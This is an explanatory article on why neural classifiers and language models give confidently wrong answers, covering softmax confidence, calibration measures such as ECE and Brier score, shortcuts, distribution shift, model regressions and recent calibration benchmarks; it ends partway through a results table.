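# Why AI models can be confidently wrong, and why fixing one error can cause others

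## What do confidence, calibration, shortcut and regression mean?

A neural network is a computer model that learns a task from examples, such as labelled photographs or large amounts of text. A training procedure adjusts its parameters (millions or billions of internal numbers) until its outputs fit the examples. Image classifiers and the language models behind chatbots both work this way, and both can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Both are also prone to what engineers call regressions, where a corrected or replacement network gets cases wrong that the old version got right, even though its average score is higher.

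Jason Killinger's arrest is an example of an AI model being confidently wrong. In September 2023, security staff at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, stopped him because the casino's face-recognition software had matched him to a banned customer. The match came with "100 percent certainty", according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a Nevada driver's licence with his photograph, and the name on them was not the banned customer's. A police officer arrested him anyway. According to Killinger's lawsuit, the officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened.

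Face-recognition software produces a similarity score, which measures how alike two faces appear. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* cites a brief in which two civil-liberties groups point out that this score is not the probability that the faces belong to one person. The arresting officer appears to have mistaken the 100 percent score for that probability. A former security officer at the casino said he received up to a dozen false matches a day with similarity scores of 100 percent.

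Stone, Zhang and Utter (2026) report an example of the second failure in *AI is ready, but are the students?*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a standard physics test of 26 questions about graphs of motion, asked each question 60 times, and compared the results with those an earlier study had published for GPT-4. The average rose from 43% correct to 84%, and one question rose from 1.6% to 100%. But Question 14 fell from 81.6% to 40%, apparently because GPT-5 misread the graphs offered as answers. Someone who saw only the averages would have had no reason to expect this drop. A drop that large over 60 attempts is hard to explain by chance, though differences between the two studies may account for some of it.

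### What "black box" implies

Inspecting the models would probably have exposed neither error. A neural network is a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot read the reasons for an answer from its workings. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) lists this lack of transparency among the main obstacles to using networks where safety depends on them.

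Some developers publish all the parameters of their models for anyone to download and inspect, but reading these billions of numbers doesn't show why a model gave a particular answer. Kim and Kang (2026) studied five such open language models in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, and they still had to run each one on thousands of questions to find out how its confidence behaved. So people find a model's errors mostly by testing it on cases whose answers they already know, and a test can expose only the kinds of error that its cases cover.

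### Where a confidence figure comes from

A classifier is a network that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For each class it computes a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. If $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$, the probability of that class is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

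Suppose a classifier gives a photograph logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The classifier's answer is "cat", and its confidence is the probability of the class it chose, 84%.

This calculation doesn't compare the 84% with how often the classifier has been right. Doubling all three logits leaves the answer as "cat" but raises the confidence to 98%. The probabilities must also add up to one across the available classes, whatever the picture shows. Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of a network trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. Softmax must split all the probability between cat and dog, so one of them gets at least half.

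Language models also use softmax, but on a much larger set of classes. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every step softmax assigns a probability to each token that could come next. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens to get a confidence for the whole answer. An answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a confidence of 0.36. Long answers get small products simply because they have more tokens, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 0.71 in this example.

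A user can also get a second kind of confidence by asking a language model how sure it is. The model then writes "80%" or "fairly sure" in its reply. This stated confidence is itself generated text and may not match the token probabilities. It is often the only figure available. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies that sell access to their models over the internet frequently withhold the token probabilities. It also cautions that a stated figure may partly reflect how the question was asked.

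Token probabilities measure how likely a string of words is after a particular preceding text, not how likely the claim is to be true. Kim and Kang kept each model's answers fixed and changed only the text in front of them. The answers had an average token score of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. They tested 20 combinations of model and question set. The score after the bare question was below the model's accuracy in 18 of them, and the score after the original prompt was above it in all 20. A claim that a language model "was 73% confident" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of confidence it refers to and how it was measured.

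### Calibration and its usual measure

A confidence figure is useful if it matches how often the model is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. A model for which this holds at every level of confidence is perfectly calibrated. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

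$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

A model is overconfident when its average confidence is higher than its accuracy. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, since any single answer is either right or wrong. It matters most when someone uses the model's confidence to decide what to do next. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that should pass the case to a doctor when its confidence is low. Passing a case on or declining to answer is called abstention, and it catches only errors made with low confidence.

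Hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence, so in practice researchers group similar ones into bins and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N} \, \left| \text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m \right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ the number overall. Take 100 predictions that fall into two bins.

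| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The ECE is only 0.09, but all of it comes from the upper row, where the model made 12 errors at 95% confidence and a calibrated model would have made about three. The confidence is exactly right for the 40 lower-confidence predictions.

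A confident error does not prove that a model is miscalibrated. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) compared the probabilities that several models assigned to their chosen answers with the results. GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave 979 answers a probability of at least 90%, and 26 of them (2.7%) were wrong, which is well within the 10% that such confidence allows. Solar Decide exceeded that limit, with 110 of 1,017 such answers wrong (10.8%). Good calibration limits how many confident answers are wrong but does not identify them, so someone who relied on one of the 26 wrong answers would have had no more warning than someone who relied on one of the 110.

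### What ECE can hide

Because ECE averages within a bin, overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin can cancel out. Suppose a model gives every answer at 80% confidence, and its cases come from two equally large groups. It is always right in one group and right 60% of the time in the other. Its overall accuracy is 80%, which matches its confidence, so the ECE is zero. But anyone whose cases all come from the second group will see twice as many errors as the confidence implies. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a variant of the usual chart that splits each bin into groups to expose this cancelling. Few people use it, and it requires information about the inputs that testers may not have.

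Another weakness of ECE is that its value depends on the choice of bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that a model can also bring ECE close to zero by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. A model that gets 72% of a test right and always reports 72% confidence is calibrated on that test, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

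Many researchers therefore report the Brier score alongside ECE or in place of it. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average, over all answers, of the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A right answer at 90% confidence contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a wrong answer at 90% contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The average of the two is 0.41, and lower is better. If the model had given both answers at 50%, it would have scored 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. It can also distinguish between models that have the same ECE. The model with the two hidden groups scores 0.16. If it reported 100% for the first group and 60% for the second, its ECE would still be zero, but its Brier score would fall to 0.12. However, the Brier score mixes accuracy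 with calibration, so a developer cannot tell from a poor score which of the two to work on.

A third property, ranking, can be decent even when calibration is very poor. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's forecasts of its chances of solving 87 mathematical problems with its results. The forecasts averaged 61.7%, but the model solved only nine problems. It failed the one problem it had given a 90% chance. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by forecasting 50% every time. But when a solved problem was paired at random with an unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. The forecasts were far too high overall, but they gave some information about which problems were easier for the model.

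### Shortcuts and distribution shift

Training readily produces hidden groups like the two above. If nearly every photograph of a cow in the training data shows a meadow, a network can do well by responding to grass. This rule is a shortcut, meaning that it uses a cue that goes along with the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The grass is the false cue, and many papers call the link between grass and cows a spurious correlation. The shortcut works on ordinary test photographs, which also show cows in meadows, so an average score doesn't reveal that it fails for a cow on a beach.

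A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Gawlikowski and colleagues give the example of plants, which look very different after rain than after a drought. Shift can make a model perform worse even if it uses no shortcut, because the new cases are unfamiliar. A shortcut makes the drop in performance much worse when the shift breaks the link between the cue and the answer. Shift also affects calibration, so an ECE measured on meadow photographs can't be relied on for beach photographs.

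### Regressions and flips

The word "regression" comes from software engineering, where regression tests check that a new version of a program still does what the old version did. (The statistical method of the same name is unrelated.) *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) applied the idea to models that process language. A regression in a model is usually a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) gives the standard terms, calling such a case a negative flip and the reverse a positive flip.

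A change in average score shows only the difference between gains and losses. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) give the example of a gain of two percentage points, which could consist of 100 test items answered more reliably and 80 answered less reliably. On a test of 1,000 items with one answer each, that would mean 100 positive flips and 80 negative ones, giving a negative flip rate of 8% and a churn (changes in either direction) of 18%. A new model with 20 positive flips and no negative ones would show the same gain but be a far safer replacement.

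Regression is harder to define for language models because they can answer the same question differently on each attempt. On question 14, the answers went from usually right with the earlier model to more often wrong than right with GPT-5, and a single attempt with each model could easily have missed the change.

Negative flips, where a new model gets a case wrong that the old one got right, can occur even in cases that aren't borderline. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that in extreme cases they also affect samples with high confidence, for instance because of spurious correlations. A hospital or company that sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer will miss a flip if the new model gives its wrong answer with high confidence.

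## Why do neural classifiers give high confidence to wrong answers?

Neural networks have not always been overconfident. In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that the networks of the time usually gave well-calibrated probabilities when sorting cases into two classes. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that the deeper image classifiers then in use were poorly calibrated. They trained several designs on CIFAR-100, a collection of small colour photographs in 100 classes, and tested them on 10,000 photographs not used in training.

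| Network | Wrong answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet (5 layers, a design from 1998) | 44.9% | 0.049 |
| DenseNet (40 layers) | 26.5% | 0.104 |
| Wide ResNet (32 layers) | 28.0% | 0.150 |
| ResNet (110 layers) | 27.8% | 0.165 |

The newer networks made far fewer mistakes than LeNet, but their calibration error was two to three times as large. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) reports an average confidence of 87% for the Wide ResNet, which was right only 72% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.150, no larger than that 15-point gap. Underconfidence in some bins would have pushed the ECE above the gap, so nearly all of the miscalibration was overconfidence.

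Guo and colleagues found the same problem in networks that classified news articles and film reviews. Across all tests, ECE was typically between 0.04 and 0.10. It was below 0.01 for two networks, one that read house numbers and one that sorted Reuters news reports. Both got only 2% to 3% of cases wrong, which left little room for overconfidence.

### Why training keeps raising confidence

Training adjusts a network's parameters step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit the training examples. For a classifier, the usual loss on one example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. This loss reaches zero only when $p$ is exactly 1, which softmax never quite produces. Higher confidence in the correct class therefore always lowers the loss, even on an example the network already gets right.

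With only two classes, the loss depends on the margin $m$, which is the logit of the correct class minus the logit of the other one:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p = \ln(1 + e^{-m})$$

The answer is right when the margin is positive. Suppose a network gets every training example right with a margin of 2. Doubling all the parameters in its last layer doubles every logit, so each margin rises to 4. No answer changes, but the loss falls to a seventh of what it was.

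| Margin | Answer | Confidence in that answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | right | 88% | 0.127 |
| 4 | right | 98% | 0.018 |
| −2 | wrong | 88% | 2.127 |
| −4 | wrong | 98% | 4.018 |

The lower half of the table matters for new cases because the network will get some of them wrong. Suppose it gets eight out of ten new cases right with a margin of 2, and the other two wrong with a margin of −2. Its confidence is 88% and its accuracy is 80%. Doubling the logits raises its confidence to 98%, but its accuracy stays at 80%. The average loss on the new cases rises from 0.53 to 0.82. Training doesn't correct this because it uses only the loss on the training examples, which has gone down.

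Guo and colleagues tracked a 110-layer ResNet and found that late in training, its loss on the test photographs rose while its share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who keeps the version with the fewest errors will therefore keep an overconfident one.

Large networks can fit their training examples almost perfectly, and after that only higher confidence can reduce the loss. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that the ECE of a ResNet grew substantially with depth and width, even where accuracy improved. They also varied weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that counteracts the scaling up described above. Calibration kept improving as they strengthened the penalty, well beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy. Networks with batch normalisation, a technique that steadies the signals passing between layers during training, also tended to be worse calibrated,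 though the researchers had no firm explanation for this. They said they could not claim that any of these factors caused the miscalibration.

The training data can also cause overconfidence. Wang (2023) points out in *Calibration in Deep Learning* that a large network easily overfits a small dataset and becomes overconfident. If one class is much more common than the others, the network may become too sure of that class.

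### Overconfidence in a small model with plenty of data

Bai and colleagues prove that logistic regression, a standard statistical method for sorting cases into two classes, is not well calibrated even with plenty of data, so memorised training examples can't be the whole explanation. It is a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, using the two-class version of softmax. It has no hidden layers and only one weight per input.

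The theorem gives the method every advantage. The data really do follow a logistic model, so the method is looking for a rule of exactly the right form, and there are far more training cases than weights. Let $d$ be the number of weights, $n$ the number of training cases and $\hat{f}(X)$ the probability that the fitted model gives to class 1. For any probability $p$ between 0.5 and 1, when $d$ and $n$ are both large and $d/n$ is small,

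$$p - P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{f}(X) = p) \approx C_p \, \frac{d}{n}$$

where $C_p$ is a positive number. The left-hand side is the confidence minus the true frequency, so the formula means that the model is overconfident at every level. It also means that doubling the training data roughly halves the problem but doesn't remove it. Bai and colleagues illustrate the result with a simulation that has 2,000 training cases and 100 weights, where the fitted model was overconfident throughout.

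The overconfidence arises because the fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. Bai and colleagues express the gap between confidence and accuracy in terms of the fitted weight vector's length relative to the true one and the angle between the two. Suppose the true vector has length 1, and the fitted one is 10% too long and points 18 degrees away from it. By their formula, cases that the model gives a 90% chance of belonging to class 1 actually belong to it only about 87% of the time. The excess length exaggerates every logit, and the wrong direction adds noise unrelated to the answer.

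Logistic regression behaves like the large networks above when it has more weights than training cases. Some setting of the weights then separates the two classes perfectly, and scaling those weights up always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. This pushes the predicted probabilities close to 0 or 1, whatever the true odds are.

The theorem assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution and that there is no penalty on large weights, although experiments on real data suggest that the effect is more general. According to classical statistics, if the number of weights stays fixed while the data grow indefinitely, the remaining error is instead about equally likely to be overconfidence or underconfidence. Bai and colleagues also constructed a model that is underconfident at some confidence levels by replacing the logistic curve with one of a different shape. A deep network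 is also much more than a logistic regression, even though its last layer does a similar job. The example's gap of about three points would account for only a small part of the Wide ResNet's fifteen.

### Inputs that resemble nothing in the training data

All these measurements used test cases of the same kind as the training data. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) tested two existing networks on images that resemble no real object. LeNet had learned to read handwritten digits, and AlexNet had learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet collection.

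They produced the images by a form of artificial evolution. A program altered images at random, passed them to the network and kept an altered image whenever the network gave it higher confidence for some class than it had given any earlier image. In one version, the program changed individual pixels, and the resulting images looked like television static. In under 50 rounds, LeNet was classifying such images as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across its 1,000 classes was 21.59%, although for 45 classes the program had found an image that scored at least 99%.

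In another version, the program altered formulas that draw regular patterns, with symmetry and repetition. This worked far better on AlexNet, whose median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs. The patterns often contained a fragment of the object that AlexNet named. The image classified as a baseball, for instance, had red stitching on a white background. Many patterns repeated such a fragment, and erasing some of the copies usually lowered the confidence slightly. AlexNet seems to have responded to the number of familiar details, not to whether they formed a whole object.

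Some of these images also fooled other networks. About a fifth of those that the program evolved for GoogLeNet, a more accurate network, got the same label from AlexNet. When Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidence of three different networks, the program still found images for 231 classes that scored at least 90%. They also added the fooling images to the training data as a separate class. This didn't help the digit network, which could still be fooled by new images after each of 15 rounds of retraining. For the ImageNet network, a single round cut the median confidence on new images from 88.1% to 11.7%, possibly because the patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

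Networks can also give high confidence to ordinary images of the wrong kind, which they might receive by accident. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes such as cats and lorries. Its average confidence was 95% on new photographs from these classes. On photographs of house numbers, for which all ten classes are wrong, it was still 80%, and on random noise it was 83%. A network that spread its probability evenly over the ten classes would have had a confidence of 10%.

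### Why confidence grows with distance

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that classifiers can give high confidence to wrong answers because they divide all possible inputs among their classes, including inputs that look like nothing in particular. The region assigned to a class can be much larger than the part the training examples occupy. An input deep inside the region, far from any boundary, gets high confidence even if it is also far from every example.

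Hein and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about ReLU networks. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) passes a positive number on unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. Many image networks consist of layers of weighted sums with ReLUs between them. The argument has three steps.

A ReLU is either on, in which case its output equals its input, or off, in which case its output is zero. As long as no ReLU in the network switches, everything the network computes is a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is itself a weighted sum. The space of possible inputs therefore splits into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and within each region the logit of class $k$ is a linear function of the input $x$,

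$$z_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$$

where the weights $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ are fixed for that region.

For any input $x$, the point $\alpha x$ moves outwards along a straight line as the number $\alpha$ grows. Because the regions are convex, a straight line that leaves one can't re-enter it. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

From there on, the linear formula holds for good. The gap between the logits of two classes $k$ and $j$ is

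$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_j(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_k - v_j) \cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the first term outweighs the constant. The class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ then has the highest score, and its lead over the other classes grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so its softmax probability approaches 1. The only exceptions are directions in which two classes tie exactly, and regions in which two classes have identical weights, which hardly ever happens in a trained network.

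Suppose a classifier has two classes and, ignoring the constants, some input gives a logit gap of 0.5. The confidence is $1/(1 + e^{-0.5})$, or 62%. Multiplying the input by ten multiplies the gap by ten, to 5, which raises the confidence to $1/(1 + e^{-5})$, or 99%. The larger input is further from the origin but contains no new evidence for either class.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to scale up images of random noise before a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network and only 1.5 for a digit network. Most of the resulting images were not valid, since many of their pixels were brighter than white. But after the researchers brought the pixels back into the permitted range, the CIFAR-10 network still gave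 more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of the images. So the experiment shows that the problem also occurs with valid images, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all the logits by a fixed number, doesn't help here. It shrinks the gap at any given distance, but the gap still grows without limit further out. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give low confidence on noise. For CIFAR-10, this raised the median scaling factor from 8.1 to 45.3, so the networks still became nearly certain, but only further out. Some other classifiers, such as radial basis function networks, don't have this problem. They compute their logits from the distances between the input and the training examples. As those distances grow, the logits approach zero and the probabilities become nearly equal.

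### Calibration under distribution shift

Most inputs in real use are somewhere between typical test photographs and noise, like a blurred photograph of a familiar object. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested such inputs on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five levels of intensity. The distortions didn't change the right answers, so they could measure both accuracy and calibration at every level.

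Accuracy fell as the distortion grew, but confidence did not fall far enough to warn users to trust the network less, and ECE rose along with the error rate. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE on undistorted and slightly distorted photographs, but the ECE climbed steeply as the distortion increased. The developer chooses the scaling number to fit a particular set of cases, so there is no reason to expect it to suit different ones.

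Of the methods Ovadia and colleagues compared, averaging the probabilities of several separately trained networks performed best under strong distortion. Five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters per layer were no better calibrated than the originals under medium or strong distortion, so the larger total number of parameters does not explain the benefit.

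A smaller experiment with handwritten digits shows that accuracy on ordinary test data can be a misleading way to choose a method. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of a single value, had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on normal digits. But when the researchers rotated or shifted the digits a long way, it had the best Brier scores by a wide margin and was confident and wrong much less often. Most of the other methods also gave high confidence to images from a separate collection that contained no digits.

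### Do newer image models have the same problem?

The results of Guo and colleagues suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks grew larger and more accurate. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) tested the leading image classifiers of four years later and found instead that the most recent models were among the best calibrated. This was especially true of models without convolutions. In a convolution, a layer applies the same small filter at every position in the image, and ResNets and most earlier image networks depend on this operation. Calibration also worsened more slowly with model size and distribution shift than in earlier generations.

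Minderer and colleagues found that model size and the amount of data used to prepare the models did not fully account for the differences in calibration. They concluded that architecture, the way a network's layers are built and connected, is a major factor. Guo and colleagues had made one kind of network deeper and wider and seen its calibration deteriorate, whereas Minderer and colleagues compared many kinds. Both results can hold if greater size harms calibration much more in some designs than in others. The later work does show that more accurate networks are not necessarily worse calibrated.

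It is less clear why architecture matters so much. The incentive to raise confidence comes from the loss, and a network without convolutions can train with the same loss. Lane's 2025 review of the field lists the memorisation account, the theorem on logistic regression, the ReLU result and the findings on architecture, but doesn't combine them into a single explanation. Lane relies on the 2021 study for the claim that recent models are well calibrated, but its measurements can't show how image models released since then behave.

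### Confident errors that remain after calibration

Even a well-calibrated classifier makes some errors at high confidence, as the medical question tests showed, and those errors may cluster. In *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020) tested whether such clusters can be found. They first corrected each classifier with temperature scaling, so that any cluster they found would not simply reflect poor calibration overall.

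One of the classifiers distinguished cats from dogs. Bennette and colleagues deliberately gave it a weakness by removing all black cats from its training photographs. It classified 81% of the test photographs correctly and showed very little overconfidence on average. They then looked for errors among the photographs it classified as cats with more than 65% confidence.

For each photograph, their program looks for the smallest change to the pixels that makes the classifier switch to the other class. Photographs that the classifier labels with similar confidence usually need changes of similar size. The program picks out those that need a much smaller change than is normal for that level of confidence, and a person then checks whether the classifier's answer was right. The program needs only the classifier's outputs, not access to its internal workings.

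Bennette and colleagues compared the number of errors they found with the number implied by the classifier's own confidence. If 20 photographs have an average confidence of 85%, for example, the expected number of errors is three. They repeated each search 1,000 times on random sets of 2,000 photographs. Photographs picked at random contained errors at almost exactly the expected rate, so the classifier was close to calibrated on average. The first 20 photographs picked by their own search contained errors at four times the expected rate, which would be 12 errors in the example. After 50 photographs, the rate was still more than twice the expected one.

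The first errors it found were mostly dogs with light fur or on a light background. The training data had no black cats, so a light colour had become a false cue for "cat". Temperature scaling could not fix this because it divides the logits of every photograph by the same number. A pale dog and a real cat with the same logits still get the same confidence, and there are enough real cats to keep the average looking right.

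A second classifier sorted photographs of faces into men and women. It had trained on colour photographs, and the researchers tested it on black-and-white ones. Its accuracy dropped from 98% to 81%, and even the simpler searches found errors at nearly twice the expected rate. Unlike the first classifier, it was poorly calibrated overall, much like the classifiers Ovadia and colleagues had tested on distorted photographs.

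The classifiers in these experiments were small and had deliberate weaknesses, and 65% is a low threshold for "high confidence". We therefore can't infer from these results how often a commercial system is wrong at 99% confidence.

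## Are current language models still overconfident?

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to answer questions and follow instructions, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the two charts, which show that the pretrained model was well calibrated and the post-trained one was clearly worse. Chatbots run on post-trained models, so this suggested that their users would get the worse calibration. Results from 2026 tests are more mixed. The same model can be slightly underconfident on one set of questions and badly overconfident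 on another.

### Fifteen models on one test

ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 multiple-choice questions for ConfidenceBench and kept them private, so that no model could have met them in training. A quarter are puzzles about moving objects, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter are calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer. The rest ask for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each of 15 models took the test three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 with every answer.

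The table shows some of the results. The last column, which isn't from the study, gives the Brier score each model would have received if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
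| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores. Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was by far the worst. Nearly all its confidence figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident on the puzzles and the book questions.

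ffrench-Constant and colleagues point out that five models scored worse than 0.1875, which is what someone would get by guessing at random and honestly reporting 25%. This is a misleading yardstick, because the Brier score penalises honest reports most heavily when the chance of being right is near 50%. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% scores 0.21, although it is just as well calibrated as the random guesser and far more accurate. The last column is a fairer comparison. By that standard, Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence figures were worth no more than a constant 69%, and Flash-Lite's were much worse than a constant 55%.

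The human result comes from one volunteer, so it can't show how people in general would do. The volunteer had internet access and one minute per question, and scored practically the same as the two best models. The difference was smaller than the variation in the models' own scores from run to run. But the volunteer got fewer questions right, so more of the score came from knowing which answers to doubt.

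Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got about 69% right, but Gemini's ECE was twice as large. ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that newer models are not always better calibrated. Their example is Flash-Lite, which did worse than Google's previous generation. But Flash-Lite is also smaller than the other Google models, and larger models did better within each generation. The Brier score improved with each successive version of the same product in the test. For Claude Opus, it went from 0.191 in version 4.1 to 0.149 in 4.5 and 0.103 in 4.6. Part of that gain came from accuracy, however, and the ECE rose slightly between versions 4.1 and 4.5, from 0.124 to 0.141.

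### The same models on much harder questions

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a test created by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. Each model gives an answer and states its confidence. Scale AI reports the root mean square calibration error, which it calculates by squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaging the squares and taking the square root. This gives large gaps more weight than they have in the ECE.

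An encyclopedia article, *Humanity's Last Exam*, reproduces Scale AI's figures of 18 February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 45.9% of the exam's questions right, with a calibration error of 50 points. Claude Opus 4.6 got 34.4% right with an error of 46, and GPT-5 Pro got 31.6% right with an error of 49. For example, a model that stated 96% confidence in every answer and got 46% right would have an error of 50.

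Weaker models had even larger calibration errors. Llama 4 Maverick got 5.7% right, with a calibration error of 83. The stronger models weren't necessarily more cautious, because higher accuracy can lower calibration error by itself. If a model always states 96% confidence and its accuracy rises from 6% to 46%, its calibration error falls from 90 to 50. But Opus 4.6 can't have been nearly certain of every answer. Its average confidence was at most about 80%, since average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus calibration error.

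Scale AI let contributors submit only questions that several leading models of the time got wrong, which makes confident mistakes more likely. Errors in the test may also make models look more overconfident than they are, because a model that confidently gives the right answer counts as overconfident if the official answer is wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse suggested that around 30% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the test's makers partly confirmed this.

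Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 was much better calibrated on ConfidenceBench, where it had an ECE of 0.069 and was, if anything, underconfident. The different measures can't explain this contrast. No gap between confidence and accuracy can exceed 100 points, so a root-mean-square error of 46 points means an ECE of at least 0.21 with the same bins. A likely explanation is that as questions get harder, the model's confidence falls much more slowly than its accuracy.

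### A task with a misleading cue

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested six newer models on the narrow task of matching three exam answers to their writers' ages and genders. The writers, aged 17, 28 and 45, had answered the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand. The 17-year-old wrote formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old joked about ice-hockey tickets. Lee showed each model all three answers and asked for a confidence figure with each match. Random matching would get a third of the matches right on average.

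The accuracy and confidence figures below come from sessions in which the models were not told where the texts came from. The correlations also include sessions with other introductions. A correlation of 1 would mean that confidence tracked correctness perfectly, 0 would mean that the two were unrelated, and a negative number would mean that the model tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

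| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.119 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.143 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.015 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.207 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.273 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.015 |

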